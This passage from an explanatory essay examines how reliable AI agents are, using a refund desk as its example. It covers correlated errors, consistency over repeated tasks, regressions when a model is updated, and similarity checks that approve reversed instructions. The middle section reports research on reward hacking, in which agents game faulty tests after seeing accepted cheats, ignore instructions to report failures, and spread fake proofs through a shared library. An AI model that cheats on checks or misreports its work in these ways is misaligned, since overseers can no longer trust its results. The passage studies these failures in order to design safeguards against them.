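Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are unrelated, it will give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. If its errors always affected whole families, the figure would stay at 97%. The result of 86% lies between the two. The chance of an error on the next near copy is still about 3%, but about one family in seven would produce at least one error in 16 answers. A shop that grants a standing approval after one success is relying on all the later answers being right,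 and a record of single successes overstates how often that happens.

The comparison between versions is more worrying for equivalence claims. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a typical question correctly in all four attempts. For four unrelated questions, the chance of a perfect result would therefore be 77.4%. For four versions of the same question, it was 80.5%, only three percentage points higher. In most of the families where a leading model made any error, all its errors were on one of the four versions.

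The selection of questions probably weakens the link between versions. Kelly and colleagues kept a variant only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it, which excluded families that every model handled easily. The link may be stronger for ordinary requests. However, developers released 16 of the 18 models after the questions were finished, so the selection didn't target those models' particular weaknesses.

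Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which had 78 errors in 108 answers, while the other three versions had 11 errors in total. A second model checking the first may therefore miss the same unusual detail. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked what had changed and treated the new case as equivalent to an old one, either by solving the familiar form of a puzzle or by accepting a false premise.

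Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a refund agent that judges photographs of damaged parcels is at greater risk of error than one that reads only order records. People also made mistakes on these questions. Individual volunteers working without tools got 91% of the original questions right, but nobody tested them on repeats or variants.

### Repeating a whole task

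In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 multi-step office tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. A simulated customer made each request, and a program checked the final state of the records, so an agent that announced a refund without making it failed. Each agent tried each task 20 times from the same starting point.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 attempts. So if a manager had watched it complete a task once, the chance that its other 19 attempts at that task also succeeded was 47.5/66.5, or about 71%. The table gives the same calculation for other models.

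| Test | Model | Success on one try | Success on every try | Chance that the rest succeed, given one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues: 16 answers across four versions | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 94% |
| Same test | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 69% |
| Li and colleagues: 20 attempts at one task | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Same test | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
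| Same test | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

These results also give some support for relying on precedent. If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance on every task and attempt, it would complete 20 attempts in a row about three times in 10,000. It completed all 20 on nearly half the tasks because success depended heavily on the task. Several clean runs of one task are therefore good evidence about that task, though one clean run is much weaker evidence, especially for the less consistent models. *SWE Atlas* (2026) similarly reports that coding agents' scores fall by a factor of two to three when they must succeed in all three attempts rather than just one.

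Repeating a task can't reveal every fault, because an agent may be consistently wrong. A shop that approved an agent because it always handled a case the same way could therefore be approving a mistake. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on problems from a graduate economics exam in five waves. When the models gave no explanation, adding an irrelevant detail cut their accuracy from 55% to 44%. Yet their answers stayed about as stable across the waves, at 0.86 and 0.87 on a scale where 1 means the same answer every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right on any task that called for one type of routing decision.

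*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times and also received five paraphrases of the instructions. Most models coped well with technical faults such as a tool timing out, but many still did worse when someone rephrased the request. Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of new models.

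The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied more in the order they took them. This matters when the order itself can cause harm, as with an email change just before a refund. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in the customer-service tests, though the newest models committed far fewer violations of any kind.

Progress since then may be faster. On the 16-answer test, Kelly and colleagues measured a rise from 50% to 74% between versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Either way, the failure rate of a real refund desk can't be determined from test tasks. Test designers look for difficult cases, whereas most of the shop's 4,000 refunds were routine and much more similar to each other than benchmark tasks are. On the other hand, the simulated customers in the office tests were cooperative, while a real shop also serves people who change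 their requests until one is approved.

### When an approved action becomes a precedent

An earlier case can be evidence of how an agent will act in a later one, and it can also change how the agent acts if the agent can see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this effect in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check.

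Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their colleagues' code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it did not. Among agents that saw a colleague's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

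Withdrawing the approval helped only partly. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one of them in the record still cheated. Warnings worked much better before the cheat had been accepted. After an honest colleague warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82% if it was already marked as accepted.

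The habit also carried over to new tasks within the same conversation. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a second problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting each case in a new conversation may therefore remove much of the effect.

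The cheating probably spread for two reasons. An "accepted" label may work as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. A colleague's cheat also shows a method that works, which is useful when every honest solution fails. The second reason wouldn't apply to most of a shop's refunds, because they can be handled honestly. The closest equivalent would be a rule that wrongly blocks a genuine claim, where an agent can see in the log that another agent got round the rule by giving a false reason for the refund.

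Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Susceptibility to precedent appeared in every OpenAI model tested but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Cheating can also start and spread without a planted example. According to the technology site tbreak, Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures, and one agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs. Fake solutions spread through a shared library to the remaining open problems in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes and filed complaints.

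An equivalence claim normally treats the reference as fixed and separate from the new item. But if a refund agent consults earlier approvals, each approval becomes part of its later inputs, so one mistake can produce a series of refunds that all match precedent. These refunds, like those from one delayed van, would add little independent evidence. The shop could keep a complete log for its auditors and show the agent only refunds that someone has checked against the payment records. Vaid similarly recommends labeling code "accepted" only after it passes hidden tests.

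### When the model changes

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared older and newer versions of small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming to see which correct answers an update can lose even when it raises the average score. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the older versions solved between 121 and 296, and the newer versions failed between 17 and 40 of those.

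Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign that would show which answers had gone wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence worked fairly well when they already knew the old model had been right, ranking a newly wrong answer as riskier than a still-correct one 82% to 85% of the time. Without that knowledge, which an organization usually lacks, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where 50% is chance. For programming, the difference between the new model's output and the old one's was sometimes a better guide, but no sign worked for every task and update. The models were far smaller than those behind leading agents, so the results are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is today.

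An update can also change the model that does the checking. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Qwen 3.0 got wrong 22.6% of the judgements that Qwen 2.5 had got right. The figure for the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another, so a result from one prompt may not apply to another.

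Some updates change a model's behavior much less than others. *Alteron* (2026) made 81 comparisons across three kinds of update to text classifiers, on inputs that should keep the same decision. It flagged 16 losses of reliability, but only one came from quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. An equivalence claim may be easier to defend for a compressed copy of a model than for its successor, though this was a small pilot.

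In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 produced a database function that passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. The provider may have changed its systems without notice, but random variation could also explain the result.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its model changes and building a new record of normal behaviour before it returns to work. That would be safe but slow. A faster option is a fixed set of tests, as in the FDA's change control plans. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) compares two ways of writing such tests for agents that revise their own stored skills. Tests that required exactly the earlier output lost 26.2 percentage points when someone paraphrased the request, while tests of what must remain true lost 5.8. The second kind also missed 11% of 300 harmful edits and wrongly reversed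 8% of 300 harmless ones. For the shop, checking that the money returns to the paying card would be a better test than checking that the reply matches last year's word for word.

### Whether a similarity score can tell opposites apart

Some agent systems score how closely two texts resemble each other. A program called an encoder turns each text into a long list of numbers, which represents a direction in space, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A score of 1 means they point the same way. Developers use such scores to remove duplicates, reuse stored answers and check that a rewritten instruction still means the same thing.

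Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a check of this kind from a working system, which was meant to raise an alarm when the similarity score fell below 0.60. It approved all 56 rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning, as well as all 15 faithful ones. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" still scored 0.96. The check did worst when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed, and either change could matter in a refund policy.

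The reason is that people can reverse an instruction by changing one word, but often change most of the words when they restate it faithfully. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from a different encoder, in which a sentence had a similarity score of 0.98 with its own negation and 0.96 with a near copy that had the same meaning.

Encoders can do better under controlled conditions. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two strongest encoders ranked the paraphrase closer to the original 79% to 90% of the time. But using one of them in the existing check did not help with ordinary rewrites, where the number of shared words varies. These tests used only ten pairs for each combination of conditions, and one person labelled them. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) tries to improve the encoders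 by training them further on contrasting sentences.

Two requests can have a perfect similarity score and still need different responses. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (2026) gives the example of a question about a work order's status. The question can be identical on Monday and Friday, but the right answer changes if someone closes the order in between. Similarly, "refund order 512" may be correct the first time and pay the customer twice the second time. No similarity threshold can separate the two refund requests, because only the shop's records have changed.

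Better features make reuse more dependable. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) saves money by adapting plans from earlier tasks, and it found that matching task keywords produced fewer wrong matches and fewer missed ones than comparing whole requests. In *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026), similarity is used to find a likely stored answer, and a language model then checks in the background whether the answer fits before the system reuses it for later requests. This let the system serve more requests from its vetted answers. The refund desk could likewise use a similarity score to find the closest earlier refund, then separately confirm the destination account and check whether the shop has already paid.
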